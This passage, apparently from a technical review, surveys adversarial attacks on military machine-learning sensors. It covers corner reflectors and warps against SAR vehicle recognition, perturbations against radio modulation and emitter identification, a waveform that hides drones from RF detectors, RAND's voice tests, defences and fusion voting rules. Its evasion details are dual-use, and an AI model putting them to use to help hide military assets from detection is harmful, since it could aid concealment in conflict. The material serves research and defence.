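Radar does not record colour, so a printed pattern has no effect on it. To mislead synthetic aperture radar (SAR), one of the three sensors in RAND's scenario, an attacker has to change the echoes it receives. In simulations, four small metal reflectors in carefully chosen places make a neural network misidentify most of the vehicles it would otherwise recognise. There seems to be no published test of such an attack on a real SAR.

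### How echoes become an image

A SAR aircraft or satellite flies past a scene and sends radio pulses out to the side. Each pulse is usually a chirp, a signal that rises in frequency. Echoes from nearer objects return sooner, so the radar can use their timing to separate objects by distance. The smallest gap in distance it can detect between two objects is c / (2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the chirp. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2026) simulated a radar with a bandwidth of 591 megahertz, which gives a minimum gap of about 25 centimetres.

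Separating objects along the flight path is harder. At this radar's wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, an ordinary antenna would have to be about 470 metres long to separate objects 30 centimetres apart from 4.5 kilometres away. SAR uses the aircraft's motion instead, recording each echo from a slightly different position. It also records the echo's phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. As the aircraft passes, its distance to each spot on the ground changes in a way particular to that spot, and the phase changes with it. For every pixel, the processor works out the sequence of phases that an object there would produce, aligns the recorded echoes to match, and adds them. Echoes from that spot reinforce one another, and the others mostly cancel out.

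A flight of about 235 metres, half the length of the ordinary antenna, is enough because the outward and return paths both change. At the simulated speed of 50 metres a second, this takes just under five seconds. At 1,200 pulses a second, the radar sends about 5,600 pulses in that time.

The resulting image is grey, and the brightness of each spot shows how much energy it returned. Metal right angles are very bright, smooth surfaces that deflect the pulse are dark, and tall objects cast a radar shadow. Only the side of a vehicle that faces the radar returns much energy, so the same tank looks different from each direction. Zhang and colleagues at RAND thought that a trained analyst could tell apart the vehicles in a standard set of SAR images, but that a layperson probably couldn't. Lemeire and colleagues counted 55 SAR satellites belonging to just two companies in June 2025. Because skilled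 analysts are scarce and the supply of images is growing, recognition is an obvious job for neural networks.

### What networks learn from MSTAR

Most of this research uses MSTAR, a public set of SAR images that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then labels images taken at 15 degrees. Many networks now label about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

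The test is easier than it sounds, because two degrees is a small change and all the images of one vehicle type show the same physical scene from different directions. A network can therefore learn to recognise the patch of grass. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide and no vehicle. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, when guessing would score 10 percent. A network that saw only a square around the vehicle scored 98.5 percent, so a network can use the background as a shortcut but does not need it.

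This experiment measures how much information the background contains, but a network trained on whole images might ignore it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much such networks use it. They borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint result fairly among the players. Here the players are three regions of the image: the clutter (C), meaning the ground around the vehicle, the target (T) and its shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the correct label when it sees only the regions in brackets and noise replaces the rest. The contribution of the clutter is then:

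φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to what is already in the input, and the fractions average these gains over every order in which the regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution. The network with the highest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, so test accuracy, the usual measure, did not reveal the reliance on clutter.

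Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the contrast between vehicle and ground, which differs between vehicle types but is similar in the training and test images of each type. When they randomised this contrast, the networks relied less on clutter, though the larger networks could still use the clutter's texture. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with describing the bias in 2004 and 2005, although *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) calls it "previously overlooked".

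Newer data have not solved the problem. ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil, where its accuracy reached 96.8 percent. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, accuracy fell to 22.8 percent, and blacking out the background raised it to 30.8 percent. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, reached only 16.8 percent in the same three scenes.

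Accuracy also fell sharply at unfamiliar viewing angles. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Accuracy on a vehicle type was lower still when the training data lacked that type at the test angle but included most others. At a 45-degree gap, it dropped from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, mostly because the network misidentified these vehicles as types it had been trained on at that angle. An enemy's rarest vehicles are the most likely to have such gaps in a target library.

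Even without an attacker, parking a truck in a factory yard might defeat a poorly trained network as thoroughly as the attacks below. For the same reason, an attack's success rate on MSTAR partly measures how easily the attack disrupts what a network learned about one patch of grass.

### What an attacker can change

The fast gradient sign method adjusts each pixel separately, but every pixel in a SAR image is a sum over thousands of echoes. An attacker without access to the radar's computers can only change the energy that reaches its receiver, by reflecting pulses, absorbing them or transmitting signals.

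Adding energy to a radar image is fairly easy, although a strong reflector also brightens the pixels around it. Removing energy with a second wave requires much more precision, because that wave must arrive half a cycle out of step with the first. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, moving the second wave's source 8 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by about half a wavelength, so the waves reinforce each other instead of cancelling.

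Researchers have gradually taken this into account. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) limited its changes to patterns that a radar scatterer would produce. According to Lemeire and colleagues, some of those scatterers may sit in the radar shadow, where no pulse reaches them. Ye, Kannan and colleagues, some of them at the US Army's research laboratory, argued in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) that an attack should correspond to a physical action, such as placing false objects around the target. A survey in China's *Journal of Radars*, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, calls existing attempts pseudo-physical because they apply the physics of scattering to a finished image and leave out the imaging process. It proposes changing how the target reflects radar, or transmitting interference with finely controlled strength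 and phase.

The four main kinds of attack therefore have very different requirements. To change pixels or warp the image, an attacker needs access to the image file. Simulated scatterers require access to the vehicle and the ground around it and, in most papers, knowledge of the radar's viewing direction in advance. An attenuating patch, which dims part of the image, requires a transmitter that can follow the radar signal closely enough to cancel part of an echo.

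### RAND's corner reflectors

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles. For square plates with sides of length a, the peak radar cross-section (a measure in square metres of how strongly an object returns radar) is:

σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²

where λ is the wavelength. At 12 gigahertz, plates one foot (30 centimetres) wide give about 520 square metres, close to the 500 that Zhang and colleagues quote for a reflector of that width. Doubling the width multiplies the return by sixteen. The reflectors are portable, and several of them facing different ways cover most directions.

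The RAND team tested the reflectors only in simulation. They used a public dataset of MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes, and trained the RetinaNet object detector to recognise the ten vehicle types. They then calculated the return from a one-foot reflector and added it to the test images.

| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
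| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The team also looked for the best positions for three reflectors. A published search method kept getting stuck, so they tried every position on a few images and found that the reflectors worked best when clustered near a single vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that, digital attacks aside, AI target recognition does not appear to add weaknesses that an enemy would exploit in practice. Retraining had almost eliminated the effect of the reflectors. They also expected reflectors to attract attention, since simple software can find bright spots without AI and a commander can send a camera to look. They dismissed three other ways of hiding as impractical: parking behind something large, which depends on the radar's direction; using interference from power lines; and applying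 radar-absorbing paint, which is expensive.

The experiment supports only a narrow conclusion, because the retrained detector had learned to cope with a reflector of one size in one place. The team did not search for new positions that would defeat it or test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a scene completely. They also calculated the simulated reflector's return for the Ku band, but MSTAR's radar used the X band, where the wavelength is longer and the same reflector returns less. Finally, mAP combines location and identification errors, so the fall from 57 to 32 percent doesn't separate the vehicles the detector missed from those it misidentified.

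### Reflectors in chosen places

Lemeire and colleagues asked whether reflectors could defeat a network from any direction. Each reflector covers about 90 degrees, so they used four, facing 90 degrees apart, with plates 30 centimetres wide. Thirteen numbers describe the layout: two coordinates and an upward tilt for each reflector, and one compass direction that fixes all four. The team looked for the layout Θ that makes the following average as large as possible:

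(1/N) Σ L( f( O(S, aₙ) + O(R(Θ), aₙ) ), l )

Here aₙ is one of N viewing angles, O(S, aₙ) is the clean image from that angle, and O(R(Θ), aₙ) is the simulated image of the reflectors alone. The network f receives the sum of the two images, l is the correct label, and L is the loss. Designers of printed patches average over conditions in the same way. An evolutionary algorithm searched for layouts by keeping the better ones, combining them and making random changes.

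The best layouts fooled AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, on 69.1 percent of the images it had previously labelled correctly. The rate was 40.7 percent with three reflectors and 82.2 percent with eight. An attacker who knew the radar's direction to within 45 degrees needed only one reflector to reach 47.3 percent. When the attacker knew the exact direction, the rate was as high as 99.2 percent, but the team measured this on the same image it had used to choose the position.

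Some layouts also transferred to networks they were not designed for. Those designed for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Layouts designed for the other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool.

RAND's random reflectors had no effect, perhaps because few of them landed near a vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues kept the four-way coverage, randomised everything else, and fooled the network 7.4 percent of the time. They attribute the gap between 7.4 and 69.1 percent to weaknesses in the model. If they are right, AI does add a vulnerability, because the effect depends on where the reflectors stand as well as on their presence. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the random reflectors also had random tilts, and a reflector tilted away from the radar returns little signal. When the team fixed sensible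 tilts and compass directions in advance and optimised only the positions, the rate was still 59.8 percent. They did not report a result for random positions with those same tilts, which would show how much the positions matter.

The brightness of the reflectors is also uncertain. MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so the team made a reflector's peak half as bright as the average vehicle's brightest pixel. The RAND team thought a reflector of nearly the same size would be bright enough to obscure whatever was next to it. If so, real reflectors would be much more conspicuous than the simulated ones, and the optimised layouts might no longer be the best.

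The simulation also leaves out shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. Its optimiser could place a reflector where it would block a hatch or a sight. The crew would have to realign the reflectors if the vehicle moved relative to its background, and the attacker needs good estimates of the radar's settings. These requirements are easier to meet for a parked vehicle at a prepared site than for one on the move.

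Lemeire and colleagues did not test retraining, which is RAND's main reason for optimism. A defender who photographed the layout could probably retrain the model to resist it, but an attacker who knew about the new model could search for another layout. Neither team has tested this sequence.

### Warped images and weakened echoes

The closest evidence on the second round comes from a digital attack. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) bends the image and leaves its brightness values largely alone. It places nine control points on a three-by-three grid and uses the network's gradient to decide where to move them. The centre point, which covers the vehicle, can move only a little, while the eight around it can move more, so the attack targets the background that these networks depend on.

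On MSTAR, the attack succeeded against eight networks at rates of 71 to 86 percent, averaging 78.6 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training reduced its success rate against one of the networks, a ResNet, from 81.7 to 63.0 percent. The ResNet was still seriously vulnerable, and the improvement was much smaller than the RAND team achieved by retraining against a fixed reflector.

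The team mainly claims that warping is harder to see than other attacks, and supports this with standard measures of image similarity. This may matter little in practice, because Lemeire and colleagues argue that attackers have less need for subtlety in images that people struggle to read. Both teams divided MSTAR at random into training and test images. Shaya avoids this because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so the test images closely resemble those the network trained on. Zhang, Qin and colleagues built no device to produce the warp physically, which they concede "remains challenging". They suggest it might be done with deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes.

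In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026), the same laboratory proposed a more direct use of jamming against ship detectors. The attack subtracts a pattern from the bright area of a ship instead of pasting a new one over it, and limits the pattern's average strength to a fraction of the ship's brightness. On 100 test images from the SAR-Ship-Dataset, the patch reduced the mAP of a YOLOv5-M detector from 97.9 to 37.2 percent, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. (The paper's text gives the clean score as 96.7.) The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4 to 41 percent, and false alarms rose from about one per 23 images to about one per image. The patch also lowered the scores of five other YOLO detectors the team had not used to design it.

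The strongest rival patch reduced mAP only to 64.0 percent, but the comparison favours the new method. The team used the correct labels to size their patch and place it on the ship, but put the rival patches at random places in the image. Placing a patch on the ship is realistic, since a crew knows where its ship is, but a fairer test would have sized and placed the rival patches the same way.

Turning the patch into a radio signal is a bigger problem. Subtracting brightness from a finished image takes one line of code, but cancelling an echo requires a wave with the right strength and phase for every pulse. The paper says barrage jamming inspired the method, but ordinary barrage jamming adds noise to a receiver and cancels nothing. On a rolling ship, a transmitter would have to correct for movements of about a centimetre while tracking the radar. The RAND team had already noted that transmitter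 techniques need very accurate tracking of the sensor.

| Attack | Data and models | Result with full knowledge of the model | What the attacker must do | Built and measured with a real radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (RAND) | MSTAR vehicles in larger scenes, one detector | mAP from 57% to 32%, and 56% after retraining | Put a reflector on the vehicle | No |
| Lemeire and colleagues | MSTAR, five classifiers | 69.1% fooled with four reflectors | Place reflectors precisely and know the radar's settings | No |
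| Zhang, Qin and colleagues | MSTAR, eight classifiers | 78.6% fooled on average | Alter the image file | No |
| Zhang, Qin and Wang | SAR-Ship-Dataset, six detectors | mAP from 97.9% to 37.2% | Cancel part of the ship's echo with a transmitter | No |

RAND's conclusion about the models now looks too strong, because layouts chosen against a network do far more damage in simulation than random ones. Nobody has refuted the conclusion for real operations, since the later papers all give their main results for attackers with full knowledge of the network, and none of them involved a flight.

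### Measurements with real radars

Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system. Some components of such an attack do exist. In *RCS angular control with gradient metasurfaces* (2024), Elineau, Loison and colleagues built a patterned surface that redirects radar energy, and measured a weaker return in the chosen direction, as their model predicted. They didn't test it against a recognition network, and weakening the return in one direction doesn't protect a vehicle from a radar that may observe it from another.

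Much more evidence comes from car radars. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes tests on a real vehicle in which attackers added false obstacles and shifted the apparent positions of real ones, causing dangerous driving decisions. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks that made car radars detect moving objects that did not exist, and used noise to hide real ones. A survey, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), covers MadRadar, a system that estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time before adding, removing or moving detected objects. The survey also describes a cheap method using small reflecting tags, which has worked in the laboratory but has not been verified in changing real-world conditions.

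These experiments show that an attacker can put false information into a radar without touching its computer. But the attacks mostly exploit the signal processing that comes before any recognition network, and a car radar measures at short range in a fraction of a second. To place a convincing false object in the SAR image described earlier, a transmitter would have to keep its phase correct for about 5,600 pulses while the aircraft flew 235 metres.

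A corner reflector stands still and automatically returns whatever pulse reaches it, so reflectors are the easiest of the SAR attacks to test properly. Researchers could park a vehicle, fly a radar past it from several directions, and compare the optimised layout with the same reflectors at random positions and with no reflectors. Repeating the flights with the vehicle on different ground would show whether the reflectors had misled the network about the vehicle or only about the ground around it.

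## Altered radio and voice signals against signals intelligence

A signals intelligence receiver records the enemy's transmissions, so the enemy can alter a signal before it leaves the antenna. Some machine-learning models analyse the radio wave itself to recognise the type of signal or the transmitter. Others analyse the speech it carries to identify the speaker or produce a transcript. An optimised waveform degrades the radio models' performance far more than random noise of the same power. RAND found that random noise did more damage than optimised changes to the speech models, but its comparison was unfair.

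### Recognising a signal and its source

A transmitter sends information by varying the strength, frequency or phase of a wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. In QPSK, a common modulation, the wave takes one of four phases at a time, and each phase stands for two bits. A receiver that assumes a different modulation gets the wrong bits. Friendly radios usually know which modulation to expect, but an eavesdropper has to work it out. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), automatic modulation classification began as a military technology.

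Emitter identification is more specific and recognises a particular radio, such as one belonging to an enemy headquarters. The oscillators and amplifiers in two radios of the same type differ slightly, so each radio distorts its signal in its own way, and a neural network can learn these distortions. Encryption hides the words of a message from both kinds of model, but not the modulation or the distortions.

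### How a small waveform changes the answer

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a neural network that recognised 11 modulations. Each input was a simulated signal, stored as 256 numbers that record the wave's strength and phase at 128 moments. The attacker transmits a waveform r, so the network receives x + r instead of the original signal x. For each wrong label, the algorithm uses the gradient to find the direction that moves the network's output towards that label, then looks for the smallest step in that direction that changes the answer. The attack uses the label that needs the least power.

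The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) expresses this power in decibels:

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(Pᵣ / Pₓ)

Here Pᵣ is the power of the added waveform and Pₓ is the power of the signal, both at the receiver. At −10 dB the waveform has a tenth of the signal's power, and at −30 dB a thousandth. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the waveform's power with that of the receiver's noise. In decibels, it equals the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal has ten times the noise's power (10 dB) and the PSR is −10 dB, the waveform and the noise have equal power (a PNR of 0 dB). At that level, an attacker who knew the model and the signal made the network give the wrong answer every time.

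Random noise of the same power shifts the classifier's score much less. By the rule from the toy classifier that added up weighted pixels, aligned changes to 256 inputs have 16 times the effect of random ones. Power grows with the square of a wave's height, so random noise would need about 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same effect. Real networks are more complicated, so this is only a rough estimate of the advantage.

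### Timing, the channel and noise

An attacker outside the receiver seldom knows the exact signal or when it will start. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) therefore distinguishes three kinds of attackers: those who can write directly to the classifier's input, those who transmit in sync with the signal, and those who transmit from another device without shared timing.

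Sadeghi and Larsson dealt with the missing information by designing one waveform, known as a universal perturbation, to use against all signals. They computed the most damaging direction for each of 50 signals and extracted what those directions had in common. At −10 dB, the waveform cut the network's accuracy by half, much more than noise of the same power did. A version designed on a different network and shifted randomly in time did almost as well.

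These tests took place entirely in software. A real signal reflects off walls and the ground on its way to the receiver, and engineers call the combined effect of these paths the channel. At 2.45 gigahertz, a frequency that many small drones use, the wavelength is about 12 centimetres, so lengthening the path by 6 centimetres inverts the wave. In the toy classifier, an inverted perturbation raises the score it was meant to lower. Nobody can know the distance to a hidden receiver that precisely, so the waveform has to work on average over many possible paths. Restuccia and colleagues (2022), who worked with five real transmitters, concluded that the attacker must account for the channel when designing the attack.

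If a drone carries the attacking transmitter, its normal signal and the added waveform weaken together with distance, so the PSR stays the same. But the receiver's own noise doesn't weaken. In open air, doubling the distance cuts both signals to a quarter of their power, so a waveform that was as strong as the noise drops to a quarter of the noise's power.

A sender who alters their own signal avoids most of these difficulties, because the message and the added waveform are sent together and follow the same path. This is also the most natural way to attack an eavesdropper. *Low-Interception Waveform* (2022) reports a hardware test in which such a signal reduced the accuracy of an eavesdropper's modulation classifier to about 15 percent while friendly communication remained reliable. The eavesdropper can respond by filtering the received signal, and *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) tests this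 case.

Any waveform a sender adds to a signal also makes the message harder for the intended recipient to decode. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) notes that several studies of attacks on emitter identification report how often the attack succeeds but omit the bit error rate, the share of bits the recipient gets wrong. Without that figure, a high success rate may only mean that the sender distorted the signal too much for the recipient to decode it.

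### Tests on real signals

The public data that Sadeghi and Larsson used have serious faults. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems* that many of the supposed samples of two modulations contained only noise or a flat line, even at high signal strength. They collected more than 30 million samples of real indoor and outdoor transmissions in 21 modulations.

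Their white-box attack applied the fast gradient sign method in ten small steps and reduced a standard network's accuracy from 87.6 to 9.7 percent outdoors and from 78.4 to 11.1 percent indoors. A receiver that relies on the network then decodes the signal with the wrong scheme, so the outdoor bit error rate rose from 3.9 to 49.4 percent. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent, so an eavesdropper would recover almost nothing. Without special training, the team's own more accurate model, a transformer (the design behind current language models), also fell from 92.6 to 11.7 percent outdoors, so the weakness was not an artefact of bad data.

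Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested attacks on emitter identification using recordings of cheap low-power radios two metres from a receiver. A perturbation designed for each signal, at −30 dB relative to the signal, reduced a neural network's accuracy in identifying the radios from 97.6 to 5.2 percent, while noise of the same power had hardly any effect. Impersonating a chosen radio took more power. The network attributed 21.3 percent of transmissions to the chosen radio at −30 dB, 71.6 percent at −25 dB, and 98.9 percent at −5 dB, which is about a third of the signal's power.

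The team also designed a universal perturbation using different radios and a different network from the target's, and it still made the target network misidentify 81.7 percent of transmissions. They describe this attacker as having almost no prior knowledge. But the attacker would need direct access to the network's input, because the team added the perturbation to the processed recording just before it entered the network, where the channel could not distort it.

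A universal perturbation also has a maximum success rate, which is 90 percent with ten radios. At high power, the network attributes every transmission to the same radio, so it still correctly identifies that radio's own transmissions. An analyst would probably notice if the network suddenly attributed transmissions from ten radios in different places to a single radio.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack transmitted by radio against systems that find drones by their radio links. These systems turn the received signal into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and an object detector draws boxes around the drone's transmissions. The attack waveform lasts about half a millisecond and repeats continuously. The team optimised it to hide one type of drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom, from the detector while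 leaving three others visible.

In digital tests at −10 dB, the detectors' average precision for the Mavic fell from at least 90 percent to 8 percent or less when the attacker knew the model's weights. It fell to between 33 and 64 percent when the attacker designed the waveform without using the target detector's architecture. Noise of the same power left average precision at 90 percent or higher.

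The team then placed the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the antenna and sent the waveform from a separate transmitter. They had designed the waveform on stand-in models with the same five architectures as the targets but different training data. The detectors missed at most 9.6 percent of the Mavic's signals without the attack. During the attack, four of the five missed 99.5 to 100 percent, apart from one result of 71.5 percent at 3 metres, and the fifth missed 87.5 to 90.7 percent. The highest miss rate for the other drones' signals rose from 14.7 to 18.3 percent.

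| Test | Task | Added power (PSR) | Effect | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Modulation | −10 dB | Accuracy halved | Simulated signals |
| Ma and colleagues | Emitter | −30 dB | Accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% | Added to processed recordings |
| Gazit and colleagues | Drone detection | −10 dB | 71.5–100% of signals missed | Transmitted over 3–7 m |

The attack had a stronger effect over the air than in the digital test, where the same waveform left average precision at 23 to 54 percent. Part of the difference may come from how the effect was measured, since the physical test counted misses at one fixed confidence threshold. Gazit and colleagues do not report an over-the-air test with random noise of equal power, the comparison that made their digital result convincing, so it is hard to say how much of the physical effect was ordinary jamming. They also used idling drones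 in an office and kept the Mavic on one channel, whereas a drone in flight may switch channels and will usually be much further away.

### RAND's voice comparison

Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied intercepted speech, partly because they could use public voice recordings and keep the work unclassified. In their scenario, the enemy alters a message before sending it, and the recipient must still understand it. They assumed the enemy does not encrypt the message.

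The RAND team chose an optimised attack that Carlini and Wagner developed in 2018 against speech-to-text software. It searches for quiet noise that makes the software transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. The team recorded "we plan on retreating" and produced a version that sounded the same but was transcribed as "continue forward". The attack needs full knowledge of the model. It also took about a minute of computation per second of audio, which is too slow for live conversation.

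The main test used a speaker-identification model and Mandarin recordings of 100 people. The team compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with three simple changes.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times per second a recording measures the sound. Zhang and colleagues report that reducing it by just 10 percent lowered accuracy significantly without listeners noticing. The cause may be a change of pitch, since they call this the "slow" attack and one of their notes mentions slowed speech. Playing a clip 10 percent slower lowers every frequency by 10 percent, or almost two semitones, which could easily make one person sound like another to a model. If the change had just removed detail, a recording with 16,000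 samples a second would have lost only its frequencies above 7,200 hertz.

The comparison is unfair because the Carlini-Wagner attack was optimised to change transcripts, not to disguise speakers, so its 12-point effect on speaker identification is a side effect. The RAND team found that it could succeed every time against transcription, the task it was designed for. They nevertheless concluded that attacks on speech classification have less effect than static even when the attacker knows everything about the model. But an attacker with that knowledge would optimise the noise against the speaker-identification model.

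The voice test also compared inaudible Carlini-Wagner noise with audible static, so the two changes were not equally strong. The radio experiments did compare signals at equal power, and the optimised waveform performed much better. A fair voice test would use the same power for both kinds of noise and measure how much of the message the recipient still understood.

The team also sent original and altered clips over a HackRF One, an inexpensive software-controlled radio. Both arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe, so the test cannot show whether the attack would work over a better radio link. The results for the original clips show that a poor connection alone may be enough to make an eavesdropper's software fail.

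Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that optimised audio can work. FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition that requires access only to the model's outputs, succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air and 34 to 68 percent against models it was not designed for. Most of those tests used a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room, which is much easier to attack through than a military radio link.

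### When crude distortion is enough

A sender who only wants to avoid automatic identification has little reason to use an optimised attack, because static and slower speech require no knowledge of the model. However, these methods are less effective than the table suggests, because an intelligence service can combine several recordings. At 32 percent accuracy, 20 clips of one person would give about six correct identifications. If the wrong answers were spread over many names, the correct name would still be the most common result.

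Crude changes may also be easier to detect. When the RAND team plotted recordings by their main statistical differences, the three simple changes formed clearly separate groups, while the Carlini-Wagner clips were much harder to distinguish from clean ones. An eavesdropper could use such a plot to send suspicious recordings to a human listener, who would often understand them. But many unaltered transmissions are also weak or full of static, and a filter that flagged all of them would quickly overload the listeners. The optimised attack's stealth advantage is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the plot.

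The better reason to optimise the attack is to control the error. Random noise can make a transcript useless, but it cannot reliably change "retreat" to "advance", or make a network attribute nearly every transmission to one chosen radio. An enemy who wants to mislead analysts, rather than just hide from them, therefore needs an optimised attack. Analysts can detect a false transcript by listening to the recording, but they cannot check a radio's fingerprint by ear, so false emitter identification is the more useful deception.

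### Defences

Zhang and colleagues suggest three defenses against a reduced sampling rate: training one model on recordings at many rates, combining models trained at different rates, or converting every recording to the lowest rate. Conversion removes some detail from every clip. If slower speech caused the errors, conversion also wouldn't restore the speaker's pitch, and training on clips played at several speeds would be safer.

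Training a detector with random noise gives it little protection against an optimised waveform. Gazit and colleagues added random noise of various strengths to the training data of the detectors they attacked. The detectors worked under random noise but failed against the optimised waveform. Goodfellow and colleagues had found much the same with handwritten digits.

Li, Lin and colleagues instead trained their transformer on adversarial examples that accounted for the real noise in each recording. Its accuracy under attack reached up to 71.2 percent, a large improvement on 11.7 percent, though the model still makes many more errors than on clean signals. They report that it also withstood a live attack over the air.

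An eavesdropper has a harder task when the sender's intended receiver knows about the perturbation and can compensate for it. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) proposes a defence for this case that improved emitter identification by up to 40 percent over adversarial training. It also reports that a model trained on one-step attacks can become more accurate as the perturbation gets stronger, a sign that it has overfitted to the attacks in its training data. Testing such a model only at high perturbation power would overstate its robustness.

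Other defences try to avoid confident wrong answers. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that can refuse suspicious signals, but tests it on the same faulty public data as the 2018 attack. Gazit and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual radio activity. Their waveform would be a good first test, because it repeats continuously and should remain visible in the gaps between the drone's transmissions.

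## Ground vehicles and drones with several sensors

The attacks on cameras, radar and radio receivers described so far mostly target one sensor at a time. Military ground vehicles and drones usually carry several, so an attacker has to mislead more than one or exploit how the software combines their data. Researchers have misled individual sensors on real robots and cars, and fooled a combined camera and lidar system in simulation. There seems to be no public test of such an attack on a complete military vehicle in the field.

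### Combining the sensors

Lidar measures distances with laser light. It sends out a short infrared pulse, times the reflection, and calculates

d = c · t / 2

where d is the distance, c the speed of light and t the time for the round trip. A reflection from an object 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. By repeating this in many directions, the sensor builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots that shows the shape and position of nearby surfaces. A colour camera records more detail but needs light, while a thermal camera also works at night. Neither camera measures distance directly.

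*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of attacks on self-driving cars by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes two main ways of combining these data. Early fusion combines them before the system looks for objects. The software uses the way the lidar and camera are mounted to calculate which pixel each lidar point falls on. It then attaches that pixel's visual features to the point, and a single network searches the combined data for objects. This lets the network use faint evidence from both sensors, but it takes a lot of computing and fails if the alignment is wrong.

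In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their results. It can project the lidar's box onto the camera image, for example, and accept a match if the two boxes overlap enough:

area of overlap / total area covered by both boxes > τ

Here τ is a threshold that the designers choose. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their overlap is two thirds of a box and together they cover four thirds of a box, so the ratio is 0.5.

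### Majority voting

The simplest form of late fusion is a majority vote. Suppose that three detectors each miss a target 10 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. The vote misses the target when exactly two detectors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three detectors each miss 10 percent of targets and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8 percent. If all three always fail together, the vote also misses 10 percent, so the extra sensors don't reduce misses. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Fog weakens both lidar and cameras, and detectors trained on the same few vehicles may all have trouble with an unfamiliar one.

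Zhang and colleagues at RAND expected fusion to defeat most attacks on a single sensor, because a printed patch on a vehicle does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. But a blinded sensor still counts in a majority vote. If an attacker makes one of three detectors miss the target every time, the other two must both find it, and the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for one untouched detector alone. The table compares three voting rules, again with independent errors, and assumes that each detector also reports a target in 10 percent of empty scenes.

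| Detectors needed to report a target | Real target missed | Real target missed, one sensor blinded | False target reported, one sensor deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 19% | 19% |
| All three | 27.1% | 100% | 1% |

A rule for combining sensor readings that makes real objects hard to hide also makes false ones easy to plant, and vice versa. The right rule depends on whether missing a real object or detecting a false one is worse. An attacker who knows the rule can choose whichever attack it makes easier.

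Majority voting is a poor fit for RAND's scenario. The team assumed at least one of its three sensor types would detect the hidden asset, but a majority vote would discard that detection if the other two sensor types found nothing. The enemy can also, without attacking any model, remove signals intelligence from the vote by keeping the asset's radio off.

### Attacks on lidar

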